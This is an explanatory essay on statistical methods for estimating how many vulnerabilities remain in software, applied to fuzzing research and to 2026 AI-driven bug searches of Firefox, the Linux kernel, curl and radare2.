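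Jumps like that happen because most modern fuzzers learn as they go. They favour inputs that reach new code, which makes nearby behaviour much easier to find. The formulas, however, assume that each species' chance of turning up stays the same throughout the search. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that the standard estimators systematically and substantially underestimate the remaining risk for fuzzers that learn. An engineer might have to run such a fuzzer orders of magnitude longer than estimated to reach a given level of risk. The paper proposes new estimators that account for the learning.

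AI runs may satisfy this assumption better than fuzzers do. If every run starts from the same prompt and has no memory of the others, a bug has the same chance of turning up in the last run as in the first. That advantage disappears if the harness passes notes from one run to the next. AI searches also produce far less data, since a team may be able to afford only 20 runs, while a fuzzer generates tens of millions of inputs in a few hours.

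Good–Turing can also err in the opposite direction, when many new things turn up together. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an imaginary program with a large, rarely visited section. The hundredth input is the first to enter that section, and it reaches more than a thousand new pieces of code. The number of pieces seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and *f₁ ÷ n* from 0.04 to 10.21, which can't be a probability.

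Their solution is to count the inputs that contain at least one item seen only once, instead of counting the items. In the example, three of the 100 inputs do, which gives a sensible estimate of 3%. On eight real programs, this estimate's typical error was a fifth of Good–Turing's. A tester who relied on Good–Turing to decide when to stop would have wasted seven times as much time as one who relied on the new estimate.

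The same correction works for AI runs, where one run may happen to search a neglected part of the code and find five bugs. Suppose the 18 once-only bugs in the earlier example came from nine of the 20 runs. The expected number of new bugs in the next run is still 0.9, but the chance that it finds any is 9 ÷ 20, or 45%. A team deciding whether to pay for another run needs both figures.

It is still unclear how reliable estimated maximums are in general, mainly because nobody knows the true maximum for a large real program. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways around this problem. It contains no results because it is a registered report, which describes a test before it is run.

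They plan to generate large artificial programs whose reachable code they know exactly, and check whether the 90% intervals from 12 estimators contain the true total. For 32 real programs, they will vary the unit of counting. Earlier work grouped a fuzzer's inputs into 15-minute blocks, and a reliable estimator should give much the same total with 60-minute blocks.

A team with 20 AI runs could do the second test in a few minutes by merging the runs into ten pairs and recalculating the estimate. A large change would be a reason to distrust the estimate. But a search whose total findings never level off would also pass this test, so passing is only weak evidence that the estimate is right.

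### Bugs outside the searcher's reach

Even a perfect estimate of this kind covers only what the searcher can find. The limit comes in a mild and a severe form.

In the mild form, the searcher could find the remaining bugs, but only with far more effort than anyone has put in. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* describes a program with one group of fairly easy bugs and another of much harder ones, and argues that the harder group is undetectable early in the search. Suppose a codebase has 50 bugs that each AI run has a 30% chance of finding, and 50 that each run has a 0.1% chance of finding. After 20 runs, the team would have found about 51 bugs. On average, 1.3 of those would have been found exactly once and 1.4 exactly twice, so Chao's formula would give an estimate of less than one unseen bug, when about 49 remained. The two counts would also be nearly equal, which is the proposed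 sign of a reliable estimate.

In the severe form, the searcher couldn't find the bug however long it ran. Groce and Regehr give the example of Csmith, which tests compilers by generating random C programs. It can't find bugs in how a compiler handles string comparisons, because it can't generate a program that compares strings. In *The Saturation Effect in Fuzzing*, they say they have many times seen a fuzzer find many bugs, then fewer, then almost none, after which a different fuzzer finds many more in the same program.

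This happened to them when they fuzzed a compiler for Solidity, a language for programs that run on blockchains. Their fuzzer found a few bugs in early February and then nothing new for days. On 21 February they added new ways of altering the inputs, and it started finding bugs again. Over the next month or more, it ran more than a billion compilations and found only a few more. In May they gave it a wider set of starting files, and it found several new bugs, some in a component it had never tested. A statistician who looked only at the repeats before each change would have had good reason to think the search was almost complete.

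The Firefox bug that fuzzers had missed for years shows how simple an unreachable bug can be. Triggering it takes a table with more than 65,535 rows, because the row count is stored in 16 bits and any larger number overflows them. A fuzzer that builds small tables at random will practically never build one that large. It could trigger every behaviour within its reach thousands of times, and Good–Turing and Chao's formula would both give figures close to zero while the bug remained.

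Böhme notes that the estimate also covers only faults the oracle can detect. A fuzzer that triggers a flaw in user privileges without causing a crash will record the run as harmless.

This also applies to AI models. If a model never notices missing permission checks, repeated runs can bring the estimate of unseen bugs close to zero while the permission flaws remain. A low estimate is therefore a good reason to stop repeating the same search, but not to stop looking for bugs in other ways. Microsoft's article recommends using different fuzzers over running one for longer, and suggests that 12 different fuzzers running for a month should find more good bugs than one running for a year.

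*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) gives figures that fit this advice. It models the discovery rate as falling with a power of time, between 2 and 4 for a simple fuzzer and about 0.4 for the crowd of people who report bugs to a company for a reward. Each doubling of the time spent cuts the fuzzer's rate to between a quarter and a sixteenth of what it was, and the crowd's to about three quarters. People in the crowd use different methods, so some can still find bugs after others have run out.

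A team can get some of this variety from a single model. Groce and Regehr recommend *swarm testing*, which randomly changes the fuzzer's settings before each test. In an AI search, the team could draw each run's prompt at random from a fixed list, where, for example, some prompts ask about memory errors and others about permissions. Every run would still be a draw from the same process, so the formulas would still work. The estimate would cover whatever the model can find with any prompt on the list. The team needs a different searcher for bugs that the model can't recognise with any of these prompts.

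## Reading the discovery rate and the age of the bugs found

Planting bugs, comparing searches and counting repeats all require the raw results of a search, but outsiders usually see only a project's published list of fixed vulnerabilities, with dates. If a codebase is running out of vulnerabilities, the same amount of searching should add fewer to that list, and those it adds should have been introduced more recently, because the old ones are gone.

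### Estimating the total from a falling yield

Biologists sometimes estimate how many fish are in a stretch of stream by netting it twice with equal effort, without putting the first catch back. If the second catch is much smaller, the first must have taken most of the fish. A software team can estimate how many bugs remain in the same way, by running a search, fixing everything it finds, and running the same search again.

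Suppose there are *N* vulnerabilities and each search finds a share *p* of those present. The first search finds *N × p* and the second finds *N × (1 − p) × p*, so the second count divided by the first is *1 − p*. Rearranging gives the *removal estimate*:

*N ≈ first count² ÷ (first count − second count)*

If the first search finds 60 bugs and the second finds 20 more, the estimated total is 3,600 ÷ 40 = 90. The team has found 80, so about ten are left. The 95% interval for the total extends to about 103, which would leave about 23.

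The estimate is much less reliable when the second search finds almost as many bugs as the first. If the second search had found 50, the estimated total would be 360, with 250 still to be found. If it had found 60 or more, the formula would give no estimate.

Because the maintainers have already fixed the first batch, nobody has to match reports between the two searches. But both searches have to use equal effort. Suppose the codebase contains 1,000 vulnerabilities, the first search finds 6% of them, and the second has a third of the first's budget. The searches would find 60 and then about 19, almost the same counts as before, but about 920 would remain instead of ten.

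A better searcher causes the opposite problem. WeLiveSecurity (2026) reports that a team at Arizona State University used GPT models to look for vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. The team found about 300 with earlier models, about 600 after giving three models a better workflow, and about 1,000 after also training them on the properties of known vulnerabilities. Because these searches weren't comparable, the rising yield doesn't mean that the kernel was getting worse.

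In principle, AI searches suit the removal method well because a team can rerun the same model with the same harness and budget, which is impossible with a crowd of human researchers. As with the other methods, newly added code would distort the result, so the team would have to search a single version with only the fixes applied.

### Why monthly fix counts are not yields

Published counts rarely come from equal searches. Microsoft's monthly security updates covered 169 vulnerabilities in April 2026 and 118 in May, by WeLiveSecurity's count. If those had been equal searches and the count had kept falling at the same rate, the June update would have covered about 82. It covered 571, or 208 counting only Microsoft's own entries, and the July update covered 622.

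curl shows how a decline can be an illusion even within one small project. Its maintainers published these vulnerability fixes in 2026:

| Release | Days since the previous release | Vulnerabilities fixed | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.20.0, late April | 49 | 8 | 1.1 |
| 8.21.0, June | 56 | 18 | 2.3 |
| 8.22.0, early September | 70 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 8.23.0, October | 42 | 22 | 3.7 |

Applying the removal formula to the June and September releases gives an estimate of 36 vulnerabilities in total, with nine left, but the next release fixed 22. The number fixed had dropped in September largely because the maintainers were on holiday. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, writes on his blog, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026), that they accepted no vulnerability reports in July.

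Reports also arrive in bursts. In May 2026 the project received 18 in 24 hours. Two years earlier, that many would have taken two months to arrive, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 18 May. The timing of a burst relative to a release date can easily change the count for that release.

Fix counts also depend on how fast people can write fixes. If a search finds 80 vulnerabilities in January and the maintainers can fix 20 a month, the count will be 20 a month until April and zero in May, however many vulnerabilities remain undiscovered. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, tested whether fix rates fall as vulnerabilities become scarcer. Using 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, they found that the number of people committing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. We can't tell from these counts whether more bugs drew in more people or more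 people fixed more bugs.

A change in the rules can produce a false trend too, as with Mozilla's new way of counting advisories. During 2026, curl became stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. In November the maintainers accepted five of 45 suspected vulnerabilities from Anthropic's scanning service and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Stenberg notes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that this 11% acceptance rate was below the year's average, but also that the project had become stricter. Comparing these figures with the spring's would require rating the old reports again by the new standard.

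Even developers who work through the bug reports can mistake the end of one search for a sign that few bugs remain. In October 2025 the curl team finished going through 809 potential issues from two companies' AI tools, about 15% of which were real problems. In his weekly email of 17 October 2025, Stenberg suggested that the easy fixes were mostly done and that there was "a diminishing return". That may well have been true of those tools, but by November 2026 curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year.

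### Discovery curves

Researchers have been trying to detect depletion in public records for more than twenty years. The usual approach is to fit a *discovery curve*, a formula for how the number of finds changes over time. The simplest one assumes that every remaining vulnerability has the same chance *h* of discovery per year:

*finds per year = N × h × e^(−h × t)*

Here *t* is the number of years since release. This is the removal method with many short passes instead of two. The discovery rate halves at regular intervals, and the speed of its decline gives *N*.

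In the 2005 paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla looked for such a decline and mostly didn't find one. Using a US government vulnerability database as it stood in May 2003, Rescorla plotted the discovery dates of 307 vulnerabilities across four operating system releases. None of the releases showed a statistically significant decline, and the record for Windows NT 4.0 was so irregular that the curve-fitting failed.

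Rescorla then grouped vulnerabilities by the year in which they first appeared in released software. Of the four years from 1997 to 2000, only 1999 showed a clear decline in the discovery rate. Pooling all 1,391 usable vulnerabilities produced a downward curve with a half-life of roughly two and a half years. But Rescorla considered this an upper limit on the speed of depletion, because the data couldn't yet include ten-year-old bugs from a program released in 2000. The decline was slightly slower when the data was restricted to vulnerabilities rated high-severity in the database.

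Rescorla's evidence is too weak to show that finding bugs doesn't reduce the number remaining, though the paper is often read that way. The samples were so small that he could have missed a real decline. For FreeBSD, for example, the best-fitting curve gave an average vulnerability lifetime of three years, with a standard error almost as large as the estimate. He also had no measure of how hard people were looking. If the number of researchers grew while the number of remaining bugs shrank, the discovery rate could have stayed level.

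Rescorla fitted the pooled curve to the ages of vulnerabilities that people had already found, so its total of 1,521 was bound to be close to the number found. The number found is 91% of that total, but this doesn't mean that researchers had found 91% of all the vulnerabilities that existed.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter tested Rescorla's conclusion with better data. They chose OpenBSD because its developers had long prioritized security, and traced each vulnerability through the source code to find when it first appeared. Of 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years, 87 were already present in version 2.3, released in May 1998. Those 87 came from a fixed stock, as the removal method requires.

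Ozment and Schechter found strong statistical evidence that the discovery rate fell, though slowly. People reported 39 of the 87 bugs in the first two and a half years, 33 in the next two and a half, and 15 in the last two and a half. The median lifetime was at least 2.6 years, and the true figure is longer because nobody could count bugs that were still undiscovered.

Those three numbers are also a good test of the removal formula. After five years, an analyst with the counts 39 and 33 would have estimated a total of about 254 and expected 28 more reports in the next period, but there were only 15. Redoing the estimate with 33 and 15 would have cut the total to about 100, with 13 left. The estimate fell by more than half in two and a half years, even though this data is about as clean as vulnerability data gets. As Ozment and Schechter point out, vulnerability reports don't record how many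 people were looking, how long they spent or how skilled they were.

More elaborate curves haven't solved the problem. In 2014 Fabio Massacci and Viet Hung Nguyen tested most of the published curves on web browsers. A straight line predicted best for the first 6 to 12 months after a release, and S-shaped curves did better later on. A straight line can't be used to estimate the total number of vulnerabilities because it never levels off.

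In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 2020, added Firefox from 2011 to 2020, and concluded that both had become less vulnerable over time. But in 2026 AI models found hundreds more vulnerabilities in Firefox, so the decline covered only those that earlier searchers could find.

### Why the decline is slow

The simple curve assumes that all vulnerabilities are equally easy to find. If some are harder to find than others, the estimate is too low, as it is with repeated runs of one search, because the discovery rate falls quickly at first and then hardly at all.

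Take a program with 100 vulnerabilities and no new ones. Half are easy, with a half-life of six months, and half are hard, with a half-life of ten years. On average, people would find:

| Year | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5 | 3.3 | 40.8 |
| 2 | 9.4 | 3.1 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

After two years, the removal formula would give a total of 59 bugs, with about six left, but 47 would actually be left. After ten years, 25 would be left.

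Rescorla suspected that some vulnerabilities in real software are obvious enough for several people to find, while a large number remain almost entirely undiscovered. This mix could explain why people sometimes rediscover vulnerabilities, which would almost never happen if the supply were endless and every bug were equally hard to find.

The slow tail also raises the typical age of the bugs found once the easy ones are used up. In the example, every vulnerability was there at the start, so any found in year ten is at least ten years old.

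### The age of newly found bugs

Stenberg (2026), in *Approaching zero bugs?*, proposes using the age of newly found bugs to judge whether a project has few left. If tools can find almost every bug, they should soon run out of old vulnerabilities and find only recent mistakes. The age of new finds should then fall towards zero, and the rate of bug fixes should drop too.

curl is a good place to try this because it has unusually good records. For each confirmed vulnerability, Stenberg searches the project's history for the exact change that introduced it. In December 2024, when there were 161 of them, the median vulnerability had existed for 2,583 days before the fix, or a little over seven years, according to Stenberg (2024), in *A twenty-five years old curl bug*.

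In April 2026 Stenberg published graphs of both measures, and neither had started to fall. He concluded that curl was not close to zero bugs, but warned that one project is very weak evidence. In his weekly email of 8 May 2026, he described the ages as "rather stable", with an average of eight years and a median of seven.

curl's June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project, even though a scan with Mythos Preview in May had led to only one confirmed vulnerability. One of the 18 had been in the code since March 2001, making it the oldest yet. Stenberg reported in his weekly email of 26 June 2026 that the median age had dropped but was still over six years, and the average was still over eight. He was convinced that the flood of reports would eventually end, but didn't know whether that would take six months or four years.

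The rate of bug fixes showed no clear trend either. It fell from 5.8 a day in the April release to 4.7 in June and 4.3 in September, but in November Stenberg counted a little over 200 fixes in a little more than three weeks, or about nine a day. When the maintainers announced in October that they would handle minor vulnerabilities in public, they said they saw no end to the reports.

But the age graph shows the average and median age of every vulnerability in curl's history, so new finds barely change it. Before the June release there were 188 vulnerabilities, with an average age of about eight years. If all 18 new ones had been introduced the day before the release, the average would still have been 7.3 years. The graph could therefore stay almost flat for a year after the old bugs had run out.

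Adding June's 18 vulnerabilities lowered the median age slightly, which can happen only if more of them were younger than the old median than were older. So the typical June find was probably younger than usual, despite the 25-year-old one. Plotting the median age of each release's new finds separately would show this much sooner, and is closer to the sign that Stenberg was looking for in June.

Even that graph would need careful reading, because age depends on several things besides how many bugs are left:

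- **The age of the code.** About 61% of the lines in OpenBSD at the end of Ozment and Schechter's study dated from before it began, and so did 62% of the vulnerabilities. Old bugs were common mainly because old code was.
- **Where people search.** Google's Fuzzilli and BigSleep look at newly added code in V8, so they would find young bugs even if the old code were full of vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg, many researchers now run AI models over curl's latest security fixes as soon as they appear, which has the same effect.
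- **The time it takes to find anything.** A new release always looks clean. Stenberg made this point in his weekly email of 3 July 2026 about a graph in which the number of known vulnerabilities per line of code slopes down to zero at the latest release. The release with the most known vulnerabilities is 7.34.0, with 101 of the 206 then known, according to Stenberg (2026), in *A curl mountain movie*. It dates from 2013, so people have had a long time to find them.

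The age of curl's minor bugs may be a poor guide to the age of its severe ones. Nearly all of curl's recent vulnerabilities are low or medium on its own scale. The October release fixed a vulnerability that was only the third the project had rated high since the start of 2021. curl's table of vulnerabilities lists 8.12.0 as the first affected version, so that bug was less than two years old, but three cases are far too few to show a trend.

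A larger study suggests that the average age of bugs can rise even while people are finding plenty of them. In 2022 Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated how long vulnerabilities had existed in large open-source projects. The overall average was about four years, and project averages ranged from about two years in Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, to about seven in OpenSSL. The average age of the vulnerabilities fixed each year had been increasing, partly because the code was getting older.

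### New vulnerabilities

So far the stock has only shrunk, but developers keep adding to it. Suppose they add *b* severe vulnerabilities a year, and each one in the code has a chance *h* per year of being found and fixed. A stock of *S* then loses *h × S* a year and gains *b*. It stops changing when the two are equal:

*steady stock = b ÷ h*

The discovery rate *h* is 0.693 divided by the half-life in years. With 20 new severe vulnerabilities a year and a half-life of two years, the stock settles at about 58. If better searching cuts the half-life to three months, the stock settles at about seven.

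In both cases people find 20 a year, because once the stock is steady they find vulnerabilities as fast as developers add them. A count that has returned to normal after a surge could therefore mean a large stock or a small one. But the median age of the finds in a steady state equals the half-life, so it would be two years in one case and three months in the other. This is a good argument for Stenberg's measure, at least when people search old and new code equally hard.

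The model also predicts the transition. When the half-life drops from two years to three months, discoveries jump from 20 a year to a rate of about 160 a year, because the better search is working through a backlog of 58 bugs. Most of the bugs found early on are old. A year later, the backlog is down to about ten, the discovery rate is close to 30 a year, and most of the remaining bugs are new. We would therefore expect a surge of old bugs, like the one in curl, at the start of either a successful clean-up or a very long one.

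Because the average age in a steady state is *1 ÷ h*, the stock also equals the yearly inflow times the average age. curl published about 16 vulnerabilities a year between May 2021 and December 2024, with an average age of around eight years. If it was finding them as fast as it added them, about 130 were latent at the end of 2024, mostly minor ones. By mid-October 2026 it had published 76 more, some of which were introduced after 2024. The estimate of 130 is probably too low, since the average age leaves out bugs that nobody has found. It would still have been a useful warning that a project publishing a dozen or so vulnerabilities a year could have a hundred more in its code.

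New code matters so much because it has had the least scrutiny. In a 2024 article on memory safety, Google's Jeff Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert calculated that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. They based this on the average lifetimes of known vulnerabilities and assumed that the number remaining decays exponentially. Their estimate leaves out any bugs too hard for earlier searchers to find, so the true difference may be smaller.

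Old code can still contain most of a program's vulnerabilities because there is so much of it. If 90% of a program is old and has a fifth as many vulnerabilities per line as the rest, the old part contains 64% of the total. A project that checks only its new code adds fewer new vulnerabilities but leaves most of the existing ones in place.

In V8, the overlap between Fuzzilli and BigSleep, taken as 25%, implied that developers had added about 100 to 170 vulnerabilities in six months. At that rate, the code would contain roughly 75 to 125 of them at any time if their half-life were three months, but only six to ten if it were one week. So even a project that adds vulnerabilities quickly can have few at once if it searches each change straight away.

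AI could raise or lower the inflow of new bugs. It can write code far faster than people can, so the inflow could rise even if each line is as safe as before. In the autumn of 2026, someone used AI agents to translate curl's 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors, in a little more than three weeks. Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language would have prevented only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl had confirmed that year. The other 67 were mistakes that a programmer or a model can make in any language. But a model that reviews each change before release can stop bugs from entering the stock. If the review caught 80% of them, an inflow of 20 a year would fall to four, and the steady stock would also shrink by 80%.

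Fixes also add vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes that the AI tools sometimes suggest fixes that are incomplete or "downright buggy". This matters more during a large clean-up than in normal times. If one fix in 20 introduced a new severe vulnerability, a steady inflow of 20 a year would rise only to about 21. At the same rate, the 423 security fixes that Mozilla shipped in April 2026 would have introduced about 21 new vulnerabilities, nearly as many as it used to fix in a typical month.

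These additions limit how long a clean-up lasts. ISRG, the non-profit that runs the Let's Encrypt certificate service, guesses in *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026) that well-resourced projects could remove as much as 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026. That would leave three in the project with a steady stock of 58. If the project then returned to its old way of searching, which gave vulnerabilities a two-year half-life, it would have about 30 after two years.

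## Checking an estimate against what the next model finds

Each method described so far assumes something that its own data can't test, such as that unknown bugs are as easy to find as known ones. A later search can test the estimate. The team writes down a range for the number of severe vulnerabilities left in one version of the code, keeps that version, and waits for a different or stronger model to search it.

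A later search gives a minimum for how many vulnerabilities were left but no maximum, so it can show that an estimate was too low much more reliably than it can show that one was too high. Suppose a team estimates that 20 to 60 severe vulnerabilities are left. If the next model finds 90 that were already in the code, the estimate was too low, whatever method produced it. If the next model finds five, the estimate may have been too high, or the second search may have been poor.

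Several projects had two or more large AI searches in 2026. The later searches usually differed from the earlier ones in more than the model used, so they are only rough tests of an estimate.

### Firefox

After Opus 4.6 found 14 severe bugs in Firefox, a February estimate of 80% recall (the share of bugs found) would have predicted about four more. Mythos Preview found 180 in April. To predict that many, the February estimate would have had to put recall at about 7% (14 out of 194).

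The April search has now had a test of its own. On 5 November OpenAI, the company that makes the GPT models, released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its GPT-6 Astra model tuned for security work. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model had found 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated high. It had also shown that 30 known bugs were more severe than people had thought. Mozilla rated both the 81 and April's 180, so the two counts are comparable:

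*180 ÷ (180 + 81) ≈ 69%*

If all 81 were in the code in April, Mythos Preview had found at most 69% of the severe vulnerabilities that the two models could find between them.

The 30 re-rated bugs are harder to classify. Counting them as severe bugs that the April search missed lowers the share to 62%. But somebody had already found them, and if that was by April, counting them as found raises the share to 72%.

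Other changes to the calculation matter more. Each row of this table changes one thing and leaves the rest as in the first row:

| Change | Found by April | Missed | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 81 | 69% |
| Count the 30 re-rated bugs as missed | 180 | 111 | 62% |
| Count the 30 re-rated bugs as found | 210 | 81 | 72% |
| Count all 152 of Mozilla's other April fixes as severe | 332 | 81 | 80% |
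| Include February's 14 and roughly 75 severe bugs fixed in 2025 | 269 | 81 | 77% |
| Assume that 20 of the 81 are in code added since April | 180 | 61 | 75% |
| Assume that other people found another 81 old ones | 180 | 162 | 53% |
| Assume that GPT-6 Cyber found a fifth of what was left | 180 | 405 | 31% |

Including earlier finds raises the share of vulnerabilities found without changing the number missed. If the count went back ten years, with finds each year at the 2025 rate, the share would rise to about 92%, but the same 81 would still have been missed.

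Firefox changes quickly, so some of the 81 bugs may not have been present in Firefox 150. Excluding those bugs is a valid correction, and Mozilla could make it exactly by checking each one against that version's code.

Other people quite plausibly found many old bugs too. Mozilla rated the first 20 entries in its 13 October advisory, *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), as high severity. An OpenAI researcher reported six of these, which may be among the 81. Mozilla's staff reported nine, and other people reported five. So people outside OpenAI reported at least 14 of the severe bugs fixed in that release, though some may be in new code. OpenAI's earlier models had also found critical vulnerabilities in major browsers by June, according to *Daybreak* (2026), OpenAI's announcement about its security programme.

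A monthly count of severe fixes from May to November would narrow this down. The advisories are a poor source for that count, because Mozilla changed how it lists bugs during that period and an advisory doesn't show whether a bug already existed in April.

The last row matters most, and it is a guess about GPT-6 Cyber's recall. In general, let *F* be the number found by the first search and *L* the number found later. Let *a* be the fraction of the later finds that were already in the code, and *r* the later search's recall on whatever was left. Then

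*share found = F ÷ (F + a × L ÷ r)*

The simple back-test sets both *a* and *r* to 1. Lowering *a* raises Mythos Preview's share, but lowering *r* can reduce it almost to zero. If GPT-6 Cyber missed even a third of the old severe bugs, the effect of those misses would outweigh the correction for 20 new ones. Mythos Preview's share of everything that late-2026 models can find is therefore probably below 69%.

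### Linux

OpenAI's searches of the Linux kernel allow a cleaner comparison because they used the same harness with two models. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July, produced working exploits for 166 vulnerabilities. In October, a model specialised in security produced them for 948, at a cost of $1.2 million, according to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*. Each of the 948 lets an ordinary user take full control of the machine, which is OpenAI's criterion rather than a severity rating by the kernel's maintainers.

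Accounts differ on which model this was. Bot Mutiny names GPT-6 Cyber, while Fikar, in *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře*, names GPT-5.6 Cyber.

Several reports say that the model "reproduced" 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities, which sounds as if OpenAI had given it a list of known ones. If so, the number would say little about latent bugs. But Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, describes a search that started from the code:

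1. Scout agents picked out the parts of the kernel most worth auditing.
2. Analyst agents read those parts and flagged suspicious logic.
3. Triage agents started isolated virtual machines and tested whether each suspected bug was real.
4. Exploit agents tried to use the confirmed bugs against the kernel's standard defences, and drafted patches.

A "reproduced" vulnerability is one that passed the third step, so the 1,724 are finds. Of these, 948 also passed the fourth step.

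Some of the 948 Linux kernel flaws that OpenAI's model found may already have been known. According to Fadilpašić's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (2026), people were already discussing a third of them in public. If other researchers had found that third independently, about 630 were new. But InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that OpenAI had sent 304 findings to the kernel's developers, which is also about a third of the 948, so some of the public discussion may have been about OpenAI's own reports.

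The October run can be used to estimate what share of the vulnerabilities the July model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had found. If the October model found all 166 of the July vulnerabilities again, GPT-5.6 Sol had found 166 of 948, or 18%. If developers had fixed all 166 by October, it had found 166 of 1,114, or 15%. Both percentages are too high, because the October run surely missed some vulnerabilities too.

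Both counts are of working exploits, so they depend on how well a model exploits bugs as well as how well it finds them. The October model's count was 5.7 times as high, but GPT-5.6 Sol may have found many bugs that it couldn't exploit, so the October model's advantage in finding bugs could be smaller. The number of vulnerabilities each model confirmed at the third step would be a better comparison.

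The count of severe vulnerabilities also depends on how the kernel is configured. OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) reports 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities with confirmed root exploits, but only 21 of the exploits worked in the hardened configuration that Google uses for a hacking contest. Anyone forecasting how many severe Linux vulnerabilities the next model will find has to specify the configuration.

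The search covered only 7% of the kernel, the 2.8 million lines that the scout agents selected, according to OpenNET. Scaling 948 up to the whole kernel would give about 13,500, which is very probably far too high because the agents chose the most promising code. But an estimate based only on repeats or overlaps within that 7% would leave out any vulnerabilities in the other 93%.

A forecast made in June would have been even less accurate. That month, The Hacker News (2026) listed 24 exploits of this type that OpenAI's programme had produced for Linux. Anyone who assumed those were most of the total would have been wrong by a factor of about 40 within five months.

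### curl and radare2

By the time Mythos Preview scanned curl, the project had used several AI scanners. The model found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier tools had found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found.

That may be true of that scan, but it was a poor guide to how many vulnerabilities were left. curl's next three releases fixed 49. Some were probably in newer code, but a forecast of "at most ten vulnerabilities of any severity" would still almost certainly have failed. Nearly all were low or medium on curl's scale. Only one of the later finds is known to have a high rating, and it was already in the code when Mythos Preview scanned it. A forecast of "at most two severe vulnerabilities left" would therefore have held up so far.

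radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs, gave a very different result. Its maintainer, pancake (2026), in *Myths in R2Land*, had early access to OpenAI's security tools and fixed every bug they found. In October he signed the project up for Anthropic's free scanning service. Two weeks later he received 372 reports, each with a way to reproduce the bug. He tested them and spotted no false positives.

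The 372 reports show that many bugs were left in radare2 when OpenAI's tools ran out of findings, unless most of those bugs were only months old. A team watching the tools at that point might reasonably have concluded that few were left.

The number grew further as pancake worked through the reports. He used AI agents to identify the pattern behind each bug and look for the same mistake elsewhere, and one report could lead to four more bugs. He ended up with roughly 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that would need a redesign. The count from a second search can therefore be anything from 372 to 1,500, depending on when the counting stops and which findings count as the same bug.

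Much of the contrast between curl's one vulnerability and radare2's 372 comes from who rated the bugs. Of the 45 suspected vulnerabilities that Anthropic's service later sent curl, 41 were real faults, but the maintainers classed most of these as ordinary bugs. The 372 reports for radare2 range from sandbox escapes to denial of service, and their severity labels come from Anthropic's service, not from the maintainer. Counting all 41 faults in curl and all 372 reports for radare2 gives about 0.22 per thousand lines for curl and at most 0.37 for radare2, a much smaller gap. Code quality may explain some of the remaining difference, since radare2 is a hobby project of over a million lines with one main maintainer, while curl is smaller and has had far more scrutiny.

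### A better model, a better harness or more spending

When the next model finds more bugs, the implications for the first estimate depend on the cause. If the first model would have found them with more runs, the estimate of what it could find was too low. If only a better model could find them, the estimate may have been right for the first model but not for its successor.

| Code | Earlier search | Later search | What changed |
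|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, February to April | Opus 4.6: 14 severe | Mythos Preview: 180 severe | Model, harness, files, probably spending |
| Firefox, April to November | Mythos Preview: 180 severe | GPT-6 Cyber: 81 severe | Model, harness, searching team |
| Linux, July to October | GPT-5.6 Sol: 166 exploits | Security model: 948 exploits | Model, possibly spending |
| curl, by May | Several AI scanners | Mythos Preview: one low-severity | Model, harness |
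| radare2, early 2026 to October | OpenAI's tools | Anthropic's service: 372 reports | Model, harness, prompt |

Epoch AI counted the high and critical vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations and found that the count exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May, just after the release of Mythos Preview. But it pointed out that Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits, and that the same organisations might have found many of these bugs with earlier models if somebody had paid for as much searching. Epoch AI concluded that it was unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget, though the model's advantages were clearer in building exploits, judging severity and avoiding false positives.

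A little arithmetic shows how far spending alone could go. Suppose Firefox had 295 severe vulnerabilities, each with a 5% chance of turning up per unit of budget. One unit would find about 15. A further 20 units with the same model would find

*280 × (1 − 0.95²⁰) ≈ 180*

These nearly match the February and April counts, even though the example assumes no improvement in the model, and about 100 vulnerabilities would remain. Its numbers are invented, and Mozilla hasn't said that it spent 20 times as much as Anthropic. But the jump from 14 to 180 is not, by itself, evidence of a better model.

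Some of the other evidence for the spending argument is weaker. Epoch AI cites a claim by the startup AISLE that small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic publicised. Recognising a bug is easier than finding it, and in the blind test described earlier, the best of the cheaper models found only four of nine such bugs.

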